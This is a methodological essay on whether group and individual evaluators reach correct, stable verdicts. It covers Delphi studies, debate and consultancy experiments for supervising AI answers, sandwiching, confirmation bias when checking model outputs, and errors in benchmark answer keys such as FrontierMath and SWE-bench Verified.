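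If an evaluator switches her verdict because twelve others disagree with it, her new verdict adds no evidence to theirs. Researchers who later count thirteen people on that side are counting some of the evidence twice. So deferring to a count is a form of conformity, even when it is reasonable and nobody feels any pressure. An argument is different because she can check it against the item.

Philosophers debate whether an expert who disagrees with an equally qualified colleague should hold firm, suspend judgment or, under certain conditions, move toward the colleague's view. In *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, Lalumera argues that moderate versions of the last position best describe what Delphi panelists do.

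### How accuracy can rise when nobody learns anything

The RAND Corporation's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported that opinions usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rose from round to round where the researchers could check it. Panelists learning from each other would explain both results, but individual panelists' accuracy can also rise when they merely move closer together.

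Imagine that five people estimate a percentage whose true value is 50, and answer 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average is 40. If everyone then moves halfway toward it, the answers become 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. The average squared error falls from 300 to 150, but the group's answer is still 40. In general, if m is the group's average, θ the true value and v the variance of the answers, the average squared error is

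(m − θ)² + v.

When every evaluator moves a fraction g of the way toward the group's average, v shrinks to (1 − g)²v and m stays the same. Researchers therefore have to report the error of the group's average as well as the errors of its members.

Categorical verdicts behave similarly. If everyone adopts the majority's verdict, accuracy rises on items where the majority was right and falls on items where it was wrong. On a set of mostly easy items, pure conformity will look like learning, so items on which a minority starts out right are a better test.

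Evaluators can come to agree just by moving toward each other's ratings. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated 20 experts who rated 12 questions from 1 to 10 over three rounds. The first ratings were random. The simulated experts then moved toward the average of the nearest cluster of ratings, and the researchers varied this movement from none of the distance to all of it. This alone changed Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, by 0.50, and the share of experts who gave the most popular rating by 0.43. The simulation included no arguments, so high agreement at the end of a real panel is not evidence that arguments persuaded anyone.

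### Delphi's record when answers can be checked

The strongest overall case for Delphi comes from counting studies. In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright report that Delphi groups beat ordinary group meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. Delphi also beat "statistical groups", in which researchers average the judgments of people who never interact, in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), gives nearly the same counts but reports no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

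These counts don't measure the size of each difference or show what caused the gains, and the studies used quite different versions of Delphi. If the members of a statistical group judge only once, Delphi panelists get a second look as well as feedback. A fairer control group would put in the same effort without the feedback. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that studies with such a group suggest that feedback adds nothing or even does harm. They point out that the feedback in these studies was mostly an average, with no arguments attached.

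Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* also reported less favorable results. Its 227 participants worked in 11 groups for each method and answered ten factual questions with percentage estimates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and as accurate on the other eight. However, the task did not depend on combining different people's knowledge, so the groups may have had little to gain from exchanging information.

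Panelists' knowledge does seem to matter. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow that used separate panels of computing company staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions. If nobody on a panel knows the diameter of Jupiter, for example, panelists who move toward the average are moving toward each other's guesses.

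In a two-year forecasting tournament, five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that working in teams was one of three things that improved forecasters' accuracy. This is good evidence that forecasters can benefit from working together, but teammates share both arguments and opinions, so the result does not show which of these helped.

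### Who changes and in which direction

Bolger and Wright argue that discussion can improve a group's answer only if people further from the truth move more than people closer to it, and in the right direction. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, looked for this by giving forecasters one of three kinds of feedback between rounds:

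| Feedback | Tendency to change | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Greater | Not generally toward accuracy |
| Averages of the group's forecasts | Greater | Not generally toward accuracy |
| Other people's reasons, without averages | Smaller | Generally toward accuracy |

Accuracy improved most among the people who received reasons. Rowe and Wright infer that normative influence does more to change opinions, but that informational influence is better at improving them.

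The second half of this conclusion has more support than the first. People who received no feedback had no majority to follow, but they also changed their forecasts more than people who received reasons. Many of the changes may therefore have been noise, which reading reasons may have reduced. To measure how much the average influenced people, researchers would have to compare those who saw averages with those who received no feedback. Even then, people might have followed the average because they took it as evidence.

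Content has also helped more than extra statistics in other experiments. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and revise their answers. Showing people more detailed percentiles of the group's answers was no better than showing them the median and quartiles, but adding a relevant fact made their answers significantly more accurate. The added fact also led to more changes, whereas reasons led to fewer in the 1996 experiment. The researchers had chosen a fact they knew to be relevant, while other forecasters' reasons can be weak or conflict with one another.

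Seeing how many others chose each answer can sway people even when they see no reasons. In the experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people answered multiple-choice questions repeatedly and saw only a summary of the group's answers. The group's answers influenced them substantially, even though they had an incentive to admit when they did not know.

In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) studied the same problem using forecasts of Australian rules football, asking whether Delphi "simply induce[s] consensus". Bolger and Rowe later cited this study as support for the idea that less confident people change their opinions more. That would raise accuracy only if less confident people were also wrong more often. If confidence instead reflects personality or status, the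 same pattern produces consensus without improving accuracy.

In their 2023 experiment, Bolger and colleagues used simulated groups to avoid the difficulty of assembling real ones. They collected yes-or-no forecasts and reasons from 30 people. Another 252 people then made ten forecasts each and, after each one, saw between 6 and 18 of the collected answers with reasons. Each time, two-thirds of the answers shown contradicted the participant's own. In half of the conditions, everyone on the same side gave a version of one reason, and in the other half, each side gave three different reasons.

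Participants changed few of their answers, at most just over one in ten. The changes improved accuracy about as often as they reduced it, and neither group size nor the variety of reasons significantly affected accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but less confident people did not, unlike in the football study.

This result supports convergence on reasons slightly more than the lack of a net gain suggests. Most first answers were right, so equal numbers of changes in each direction mean that wrong answers changed at a higher rate. If 65 of 100 first answers are right and five change in each direction, accuracy stays at 65%, but about 8% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones change.

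People changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then more often as groups grew to 19. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weighed the arguments in the small groups, were overwhelmed in the middle-sized ones, and followed the majority in the largest. If so, giving evaluators more arguments could lead them to rely less on the arguments and more on the majority's verdict.

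### Specialists who grade eye images

Doctors who screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause vision loss, grade photographs of the retina. They look for fine details such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, and often disagree. One remedy is *adjudication*, in which specialists discuss a disputed image until they all agree on a grade. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, note that people usually consider this the best standard for testing AI systems, but that researchers had done little to compare it with other ways of resolving disagreements.

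Reasons should help graders of retinal images agree, because a specialist can point to a microaneurysm and her colleagues can look again. But adjudication can test this only on disputed images, and in many procedures the graders never discuss those. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists in Poland graded 670 eyes. They agreed unanimously on 385, of which 98% showed no disease. Only the 28 eyes that received three different grades went to adjudication. On the other 257, two specialists outvoted the third without having to answer her reasons. The specialists fully agreed on severity for only two of the 36 patients with more than mild disease.

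The number of images the specialists resolve in each round is weak evidence of why they agreed. If the rules require full consensus, a discussion can end only in agreement, whether the dissenter was convinced or worn down. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion after group discussion are most likely to be appropriate when, among other things, the group is varied and the minority opinion is protected. Letting specialists record a lasting disagreement protects the minority more than requiring them to keep talking until they agree.

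Researchers can learn more by recording whether the majority's or the dissenter's grade prevailed. For example, three specialists might split two to one on 100 images and resolve 60 in the first round, 25 in the second and 15 in the third. If the dissenter's grade prevails on 20 of the first 60 because the dissenter pointed out details the others had missed, the specialists are not simply deferring to the majority. If the dissenter gives in on all of the last 15 without anyone raising a new point, those agreements deserve less trust.

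A stronger check is to have a second panel grade the same 100 images separately. Suppose the two panels' majority grades match on 65 images before discussion. If their final grades match on 85, discussion has moved both panels toward something that specialists can find in the images independently. If their final grades still match on only 65, the members of each panel have come to agree with one another, but the two panels are no closer to each other.

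### Separating reasons from counts

A factorial design can vary what evaluators learn about each other. For example, 400 people who called the medical answer correct might judge it again after seeing nothing new, a count of other verdicts, other evaluators' reasons, or both:

| | No count | Count: six of nine say "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 5% reverse | 15% reverse |
| Reasons for both verdicts | 30% reverse | 32% reverse |

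Here reasons have the larger effect. The count raises reversals by 10 points on its own but by only 2 points among people who have read the reasons, which suggests that people were using the count as a substitute for arguments they had not seen. If the count still added 10 points among people who had read the reasons, they would be giving weight to the majority itself as well as to its arguments. Researchers have to show the same number of reasons on each side, because showing six comments against an answer and three for it would reveal the count.

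Researchers should also avoid relying on evaluators' own accounts of why their verdicts changed. In the three health surveys behind *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, researchers invited panelists to explain in writing why they had changed an important score. Such comments can suggest causes worth testing, but the choice-blindness experiments are a reason not to assume they are accurate.

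*Randomized majority feedback* directly tests the effect of seeing a count of verdicts. Everyone reads the same reasons, but a random half see six real verdicts that favor "correct" by four to two, and the other half see six that favor "incorrect" by the same margin. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second finish with "correct", the reported majority accounts for the 20-point difference, since the item and the arguments were identical. If the groups finish within a point or two of each other in a large study, the count has little effect. Bolger and colleagues could not make this comparison because their participants always saw a majority against them.

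Researchers could also vary how much the members of the majority know, to find out whether people treat the majority as evidence or want to fit in. A majority of people who spent two hours on the answer is better evidence than a majority who spent one minute. People who respond equally to both are probably not weighing evidence, although they may have overlooked the difference.

Simulating groups reduces the number of participants such experiments need. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing real groups of five and nine would need 840 people, while the simulated version needs 120, plus perhaps 60 to supply the answers. However, reading a stranger's comment exerts less social pressure than facing eight colleagues.

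When groups meet, researchers can randomly assign people to give their final verdict aloud or in private. If 85% call the answer correct aloud and 70% do so in private, about 15 percentage points of the apparent agreement come from having an audience. A small gap is less clear evidence that people were persuaded, because someone who has defended a verdict in front of others may repeat it in private to stay consistent. The private group should therefore not announce verdicts during the discussion either.

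### Where independent panels end up

Running many separate panels on the same item shows how much the outcome depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of evaluators initially call an answer correct, researchers randomly form panels of nine, and all members of each panel adopt its initial majority verdict. Every panel will end up unanimous, with 73% settling on "correct" and 27% on "incorrect". Two panels chosen at random will agree only 61% of the time, not much more than the 52% for two evaluators judging alone.

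If one side has a decisive reason, such as the manufacturer's leaflet, panels in which someone finds it should end on "incorrect" even if most of their members began with "correct". Because researchers formed the panels at random, they can compare those that started with opposite majorities. If both kinds usually reach the same verdict, the outcome doesn't depend on the starting majority, which favors the scrutiny view. If each kind keeps its initial majority's verdict, the verdicts settled within the panels, but the group process largely determined what they settled on, as the construction view predicts.

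Items that start close to an even split are the most useful for this test. When 90% of evaluators start on the same side, over 99% of nine-person panels will start with that side in the majority, so they will reach the same verdict even if everyone only follows the majority. Separate panels can also share sources. If they all find the same web page with the wrong dose, they may give good reasons and agree in private but still all be wrong.

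## How often stable verdicts are wrong on known-answer items

Separate panels can all settle on the same wrong verdict, so agreement between them doesn't show how often settled verdicts are wrong. To measure that, researchers need known-answer items hard enough that some evaluators will get them wrong even after a lot of work.

### Sandwiching step by step

Cotra proposed sandwiching, which provides known-answer items by using tasks that non-experts find hard but experts can check. Bowman and colleagues describe it as a repeated cycle. For example, people without medical training could question a model, compare its answers or train it further until they were convinced that its answers to medical questions were good. Clinicians would then check the answers, and researchers would record how often the non-experts had accepted a wrong one, revise the method and try again. Because the non-experts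 stop only when they think no more work is needed, the clinicians' check measures how often verdicts that seemed settled were wrong. The aim is to develop a method that non-experts can eventually rely on without the clinicians.

Bowman and colleagues simplified this procedure for their own experiment. They replaced the experts with answer keys to multiple-choice questions and let participants chat with the model but not train it. Five people answered exam questions on specialized subjects. Another five answered questions about short stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read a whole story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

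| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but even their most confident verdicts were often wrong. The group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, on 84 exam questions and 89 story questions. Only 81% of those verdicts were right on the exam questions, and 88% on the story questions. At 99% accuracy, the group would have made about one error on each set, but it made about 16 on the exam questions and 11 on the story questions.

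These results are from 2022 and come from very few participants using a model much weaker than current ones. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had scored far above both the other participants and the model working alone. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible without an answer key. Participants answered different questions with and without the model's help, so the experiment can't show how many verdicts that help reversed.

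### Deferring to the model when unsure

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and proposed instead that participants may simply have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear on the story questions, but few people could have known those answers without reading the story.

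A rough calculation suggests deferring to the model could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. The model also scored 57% when simply asked each question. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would otherwise guess, she will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what participants scored with its help. This assumes the model does as well on questions she can't answer as on those she can, which is probably too generous.

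The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, since people would probably ask more about difficult questions, and get more of them wrong, whatever their strategy. But if participants did defer, that would help explain why some of the group's most confident verdicts were wrong, because four people who accept the same answer from the model share its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues add that deferring stops being useful as models improve, because people will know fewer answers that the model doesn't.

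### Twenty minutes of research on a model's answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether research would expose a model's errors. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

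For each question, participants gave a probability at three points:

- before they saw the model's answer
- after they read its answer and reasoning
- after about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools

This effort schedule had three levels, and the answers were known. A random half of the participants also received six questions that the model wrote to guide their research.

Participants became more confident in the right answers overall. In the group without the research questions, the average odds on the right answer rose by a factor of about 3.2 from the first rating to the last, enough to take someone from 50% to 76%. The research period alone raised the odds by a factor of about 2.2.

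However, participants also became more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. Their confidence rose again during the research in both groups, although they were supposed to be checking the answer. The research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose more when the model was right. But their final accuracy averaged 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

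Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the model. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

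An evaluator can reasonably become more confident after finding no contradiction. Suppose she is 75% sure that the model is right, and that she finds a contradiction 60% of the time when the model is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. She should become 87% sure if she finds no contradiction and drop to 33% if she finds one. Because she will find a contradiction for most wrong answers, her average confidence in them should fall from 75% to about 55%.

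In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead. Participants may have overestimated their chance of finding an error, and so read too much into finding none. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. The web pages may also have misled participants. A model trained largely on web text may be most likely to make mistakes where that text is wrong or confusing, and the same pages could then mislead someone who checks its answer.

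To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people at random to do the research without seeing the model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, a longer preprint of the same work, report on ten people who worked without seeing the answer, but they recruited these people separately rather than assigning them at random. The ten people's scores averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups', but varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this is at most a hint that seeing the answer first made people's verdicts more alike without making them more accurate.

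Low motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in the model's wrong answers. Participants with the research questions did slightly worse than the others in the first wave of 67 people and no worse in the second wave of 39, but the pay and instructions changed between waves.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple kinds of help they tested and to questions with two possible answers. They did not test multi-round debates. They acknowledge that participants' commitment may have varied, and that confirmation bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate, for example because experts judge them. The results show that more effort can make people surer of a wrong answer, but these limits mean they are not a general estimate of how often research leaves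 people with wrong verdicts.

The preprint also describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned an older model and could not search the web. Each person had one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong. On that question, 72 people still reached the right answer, though for 20 of them the model had switched to it during the conversation. People who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than other people's.

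### Which verdicts reverse after a debate

In debate experiments, two debaters defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that is right half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used skilled human debaters who had read a story that the judges had not. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and found an advantage for debate similar to the one with human debaters. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. By contrast, the two-turn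 experiment by Parrish and colleagues found no clear benefit from arguments.

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. More effort might have corrected these errors. But the experiments are of little use for studying reversals, because judges started with almost no opinion. In 91% of cases, their first probability was between 45% and 55%.

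Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with AI advisers, and then decided again. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against scientific articles.

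When an answer key exists, researchers can sort every pair of verdicts into four groups, according to whether each verdict was right or wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report for judges with mainstream views:

| First verdict and final verdict | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 129 | 92 |
| Right, then wrong | 20 | 52 |
| Wrong, then right | 36 | 35 |
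| Wrong, then wrong | 47 | 48 |
| Total | 232 | 227 |

The *error rate among stable verdicts* is the fraction of unreversed verdicts that were wrong both times. It is 47/(129 + 47), or 27%, for debate and 48/(92 + 48), or 34%, for consultancy. About 36% of first verdicts were wrong in the debates and 37% in the consultancies. Not reversing was therefore modest evidence that a verdict was right in the debates, but hardly any evidence in the consultancies.

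Debate and consultancy were about equally good at correcting mistakes. Judges reversed 43% of their wrong verdicts after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. But they reversed only 13% of their right verdicts after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Reversals of right verdicts made up 8.6% of all verdicts in the debates and 22.9% in the consultancies. Verdicts were more stable in the debates, with a total reversal rate of 24% compared with 38%, but these totals alone don't show that nearly all of the difference came from right verdicts.

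Judges with skeptical views showed a smaller difference. By the same calculation, 28% of their stable verdicts were wrong in debate and 32% in consultancy, and their patterns of reversal did not differ significantly between the two.

The consultancies also allow a more direct test of what surviving an argument shows, because the adviser sometimes agreed with the judge's first verdict and sometimes opposed it. The table combines both groups of judges:

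| | Adviser agreed | Adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 225 | 223 |
| Wrong at first | 40% | 37% |
| Verdicts that did not reverse | 194 | 90 |
| Wrong among those | 38% | 23% |

When the adviser agreed, judges kept most of their verdicts, but the verdicts they kept were wrong nearly as often as their first verdicts. Judges kept far fewer verdicts when the adviser disagreed. Those verdicts were considerably more accurate, though nearly a quarter were still wrong. This partly supports the scrutiny view, since a stable verdict was more likely to be correct if the judge had heard the case against it.

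The study had no group that judged the claims again without hearing arguments, so some of the reversals may be noise. Each judge also gave many verdicts, which makes all of these figures less precise than they would be with the same number of independent verdicts.

Extra effort can make a surviving verdict less likely to be right. In Aslett and colleagues' online search experiment, people changed right verdicts on false articles about three times as often as wrong ones. A verdict on those articles that survived the search would therefore have been less likely to be right than an average verdict before the search.

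The error rate among stable verdicts also depends on how many first verdicts are wrong. Among mainstream judges in the debates, 87% of right verdicts and 57% of wrong ones survived. At those survival rates, 7% of stable verdicts would be wrong if 90% of first verdicts were right, and 40% would be wrong if half were right. Researchers should therefore report both survival rates, since a low error rate may mean only that the items were easy. If a schedule has more than two effort levels, they also have to decide in advance which verdicts count as stable, such as those that did not reverse at either of the last two steps.

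### Why a wrong verdict can be confident and stable

The psychologist Asher Koriat studied confidence by giving people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who chose the more common answer were more confident than those who chose the other one, even on questions where the common answer was wrong. Confidence seems to be a good guide to accuracy on most tests because the most common answer is usually right.

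Koriat explains this by proposing that people bring to mind a small sample of considerations, choose the answer most of them favor, and feel more confident the more consistently the sample favors it. People with similar knowledge draw on much the same pool of considerations. If most of that pool favors the wrong answer, most people will choose it and feel surer than the few who choose correctly.

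The same process could make wrong verdicts more stable than right ones. Suppose 70% of the considerations about an item favor the wrong answer, and each evaluator thinks of seven at random and sides with the majority of them. About 87% of evaluators will then choose the wrong answer. If they judge again with seven fresh considerations, about 87% of those who were wrong will repeat their verdict, but only about 13% of those who were right will repeat theirs.

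If evaluators considered 21 points instead of seven, the share choosing the wrong answer would rise to about 97%, and their verdicts would hardly ever change after that. The reversal curve would flatten as they converged on the mistake. To correct it, they would need information from outside the shared pool, such as the manufacturer's leaflet for the misstated dose. This only illustrates how effort can settle people on a wrong answer, because real evaluators remember their earlier reasons and give some more weight than others.

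In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that judges' accuracy did not vary meaningfully with their confidence, and that the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

A set of known-answer items should therefore include some that most evaluators initially get wrong. Researchers should report the error rate among stable verdicts separately for these items. The average error rate over all items can be low even if nearly every stable verdict on these items is wrong, because most evaluators start out right on most items.

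### What a set of verdicts without errors can show

If 60 independent stable verdicts on known-answer items are all right, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 60 verdicts would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

In general, if n independent verdicts contain no errors, the upper limit p on the error rate is the solution to

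(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n. The table shows how many verdicts without errors researchers need for different limits:

| Upper limit on the error rate | Stable verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

One error among 60 verdicts would raise the upper limit from 5% to about 8%. Researchers also need to start with more verdicts than the table shows, because some will reverse. If three-quarters are stable, they need about 400 verdicts to get 300 stable ones.

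The verdicts have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the 60 verdicts come from five people who each judge the same 12 items. If an item that misleads one person misleads all five, the study has only 12 independent results, and the upper limit is 22%, not 5%. To fix this, the study would need more items, not more evaluators. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for example, the 106 participants considered about 1,270 wrong answers from the model in total, but these came from only 12 questions. If several of those questions happened to have unusually misleading sources online, confidence could have risen for reasons that don't apply to most wrong answers.

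An evaluator can also repeat the same mistake across verdicts, for example by misunderstanding the instructions. To get close to 60 independent results, researchers would need 60 evaluators working alone, each judging a different item. Even then, the 5% limit would apply only to similar items and evaluators, and only if the answer key was right.

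## Whether known-answer results carry over to questions without an answer key

Suppose a study finds that 10% of stable verdicts on known-answer items are wrong. The researchers would like to apply this figure to the advice about a family dispute, which nobody can check. To do so, they have to assume that stable verdicts are wrong equally often on both kinds of item, provided the items are alike in every respect the researchers can observe. In symbols,

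Pr(wrong | stable, x, key) = Pr(wrong | stable, x, no key),

where x stands for the observable features, such as the subject, how evaluators split at first and how long they worked.

Known-answer items and items without a key can differ in how often they divide evaluators. Suppose 80% of the stable verdicts on known-answer items concern questions on which evaluators mostly agreed from the start, and 5% of those verdicts are wrong. The other 20% concern questions that divided evaluators, and 30% of those are wrong, so 10% are wrong overall. If divisive questions account for 70% of the stable verdicts on items without a key, and the error rate for each type of question is the same, researchers should expect 22.5% of the stable verdicts on these items to be wrong. They can correct only for differences they observe, such as how evaluators split.

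### Why the error rates may differ

Two questions can look equally difficult but be difficult for different reasons. More time will fix errors on a question that needs a long calculation, but it may make verdicts worse on one with misleading evidence. Questions without a key are often those that experts have failed to resolve, so stable errors may be more common on them. But researchers sometimes choose known-answer questions for their tendency to mislead people, which could make errors more common on those questions instead.

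Items with a key are also easier to check. According to *About FrontierMath*, for example, the research organization Epoch AI includes unsolved mathematics problems in one of its collections only if a computer can verify the solutions. Evaluators who can test an answer can catch and reverse their own mistakes. Someone who judges advice about a family dispute has no such test, so her mistakes are more likely to last.

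Evaluators can often find the same evidence that researchers used to make the answer key. Researchers know from the manufacturer's leaflet that the medical answer misstates a dose, and an evaluator with a search engine can find that leaflet too. But when she looks for evidence on the family dispute, she may find only other people's opinions.

Finally, evaluators may recognize a test item because it has one tidy answer or because they have seen it before. They may then work harder than usual or remember the answer. AI models have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original solution or specific details of the problem text for some tasks in a well-known programming test. Results on such items are weak evidence of how the same model or person would do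 on a new question.

### Matching items, hiding the key and releasing it in stages

Researchers can *match* each item without a key to a known-answer item in the same subject, with a similar first split and similar working times. For the family dispute, a good match might be a dispute where a recording later showed who said what. If 4% of verdicts reverse at the last effort level on the known-answer items and 15% on the items without a key, the two groups differ in some way that the matching missed. Similar reversal rates would be reassuring, but the error rates could still differ.

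Researchers can also check how well error rates transfer between subjects that have answer keys. They could use the results from law and surgery to predict the error rate among stable verdicts in accounting, then compare it with the rate measured using the accounting key. If such predictions are often off by 15 percentage points, a prediction for family disputes, which have no key, should be treated as at least that uncertain.

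Researchers can hide the key by removing the decisive source from the evidence. If that source is a manufacturer's leaflet, a random half of the evaluators could search archived pages that include it, while the other half search the same pages without the leaflet or anything that quotes it. If 8% of stable verdicts are wrong with the leaflet and 21% are wrong without it, the higher figure is probably the better estimate of the error rate on questions that have no such source. To find out whether evaluators recognize test items, researchers can mix equal numbers of items with and without a key and ask evaluators at the end which were which. If they are right about half the time, recognition is unlikely to explain the results.

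With *staged release*, evaluators settle on a verdict before the answer key is available. This is already the case for forecasts and for clinical trials that have not yet reported, because neither the evaluators nor the researchers know the answer. When researchers know the answer, they can release the material behind it in steps. For a question about a drug, they might start with a general warning, then add the dosage table, and finally the question writer's explanation. If most wrong verdicts reverse only after the explanation, evaluators would have stayed wrong on a similar question that nobody could explain to them. Since a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer, researchers should give some evaluators one that defends a wrong answer, and tell them so afterward.

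These tests cover only part of the assumption, because they use items whose answer keys are hidden or delayed but could still be produced. Questions that will never have a key may differ from these items in ways that no test on known-answer items can detect.

### Answer keys are verdicts too

All of these methods also rely on the key being right. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows how much a key can change with further checking. Although expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) put the original estimate at 7% and used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, before a full human review, a notice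 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of problems.

| Problems | Original number | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
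| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

A correction can change a problem's wording or the program that grades it, so the 42% is not the share of wrong answers in the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records examples of both from January 2026. In another case, a public problem was misstated, and several AI models had correctly answered the misstated version. The estimates from different years may also count different kinds of error. Even so, anyone who trusted the 2024 estimate would have thought the problems far more reliable than they were. Solving a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so an ordinary review could easily miss a mistake that a more thorough one finds.

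SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with automatic tests as the answer key, had a similar history. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

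The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. Flawed tests of this kind are probably rarer among the other 362 tasks. Still, the audit shows that at least 16% of the full set was flawed, despite the three expert reviews. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer set's tasks were broken. The company's review using AI agents under human supervision counted 27.4%, while a separate review by engineers counted 34.1%. The engineers formed their judgments before they saw the automatic analysis, which is a form of staged release. OpenAI does not report how many engineers then changed their verdicts, which would have shown how settled those verdicts were.

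A faulty answer key can make stable verdicts look less or more accurate than they are. Suppose a yes-or-no key is wrong on 10% of items and 5% of stable verdicts are wrong. If these mistakes are independent, the verdicts will disagree with the key 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of the time, and the key will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. But if evaluators repeat every mistake in the key and also get 5% of the other items wrong, they will disagree with the key only 4.5% of the time, although 14.5% of their verdicts are wrong.

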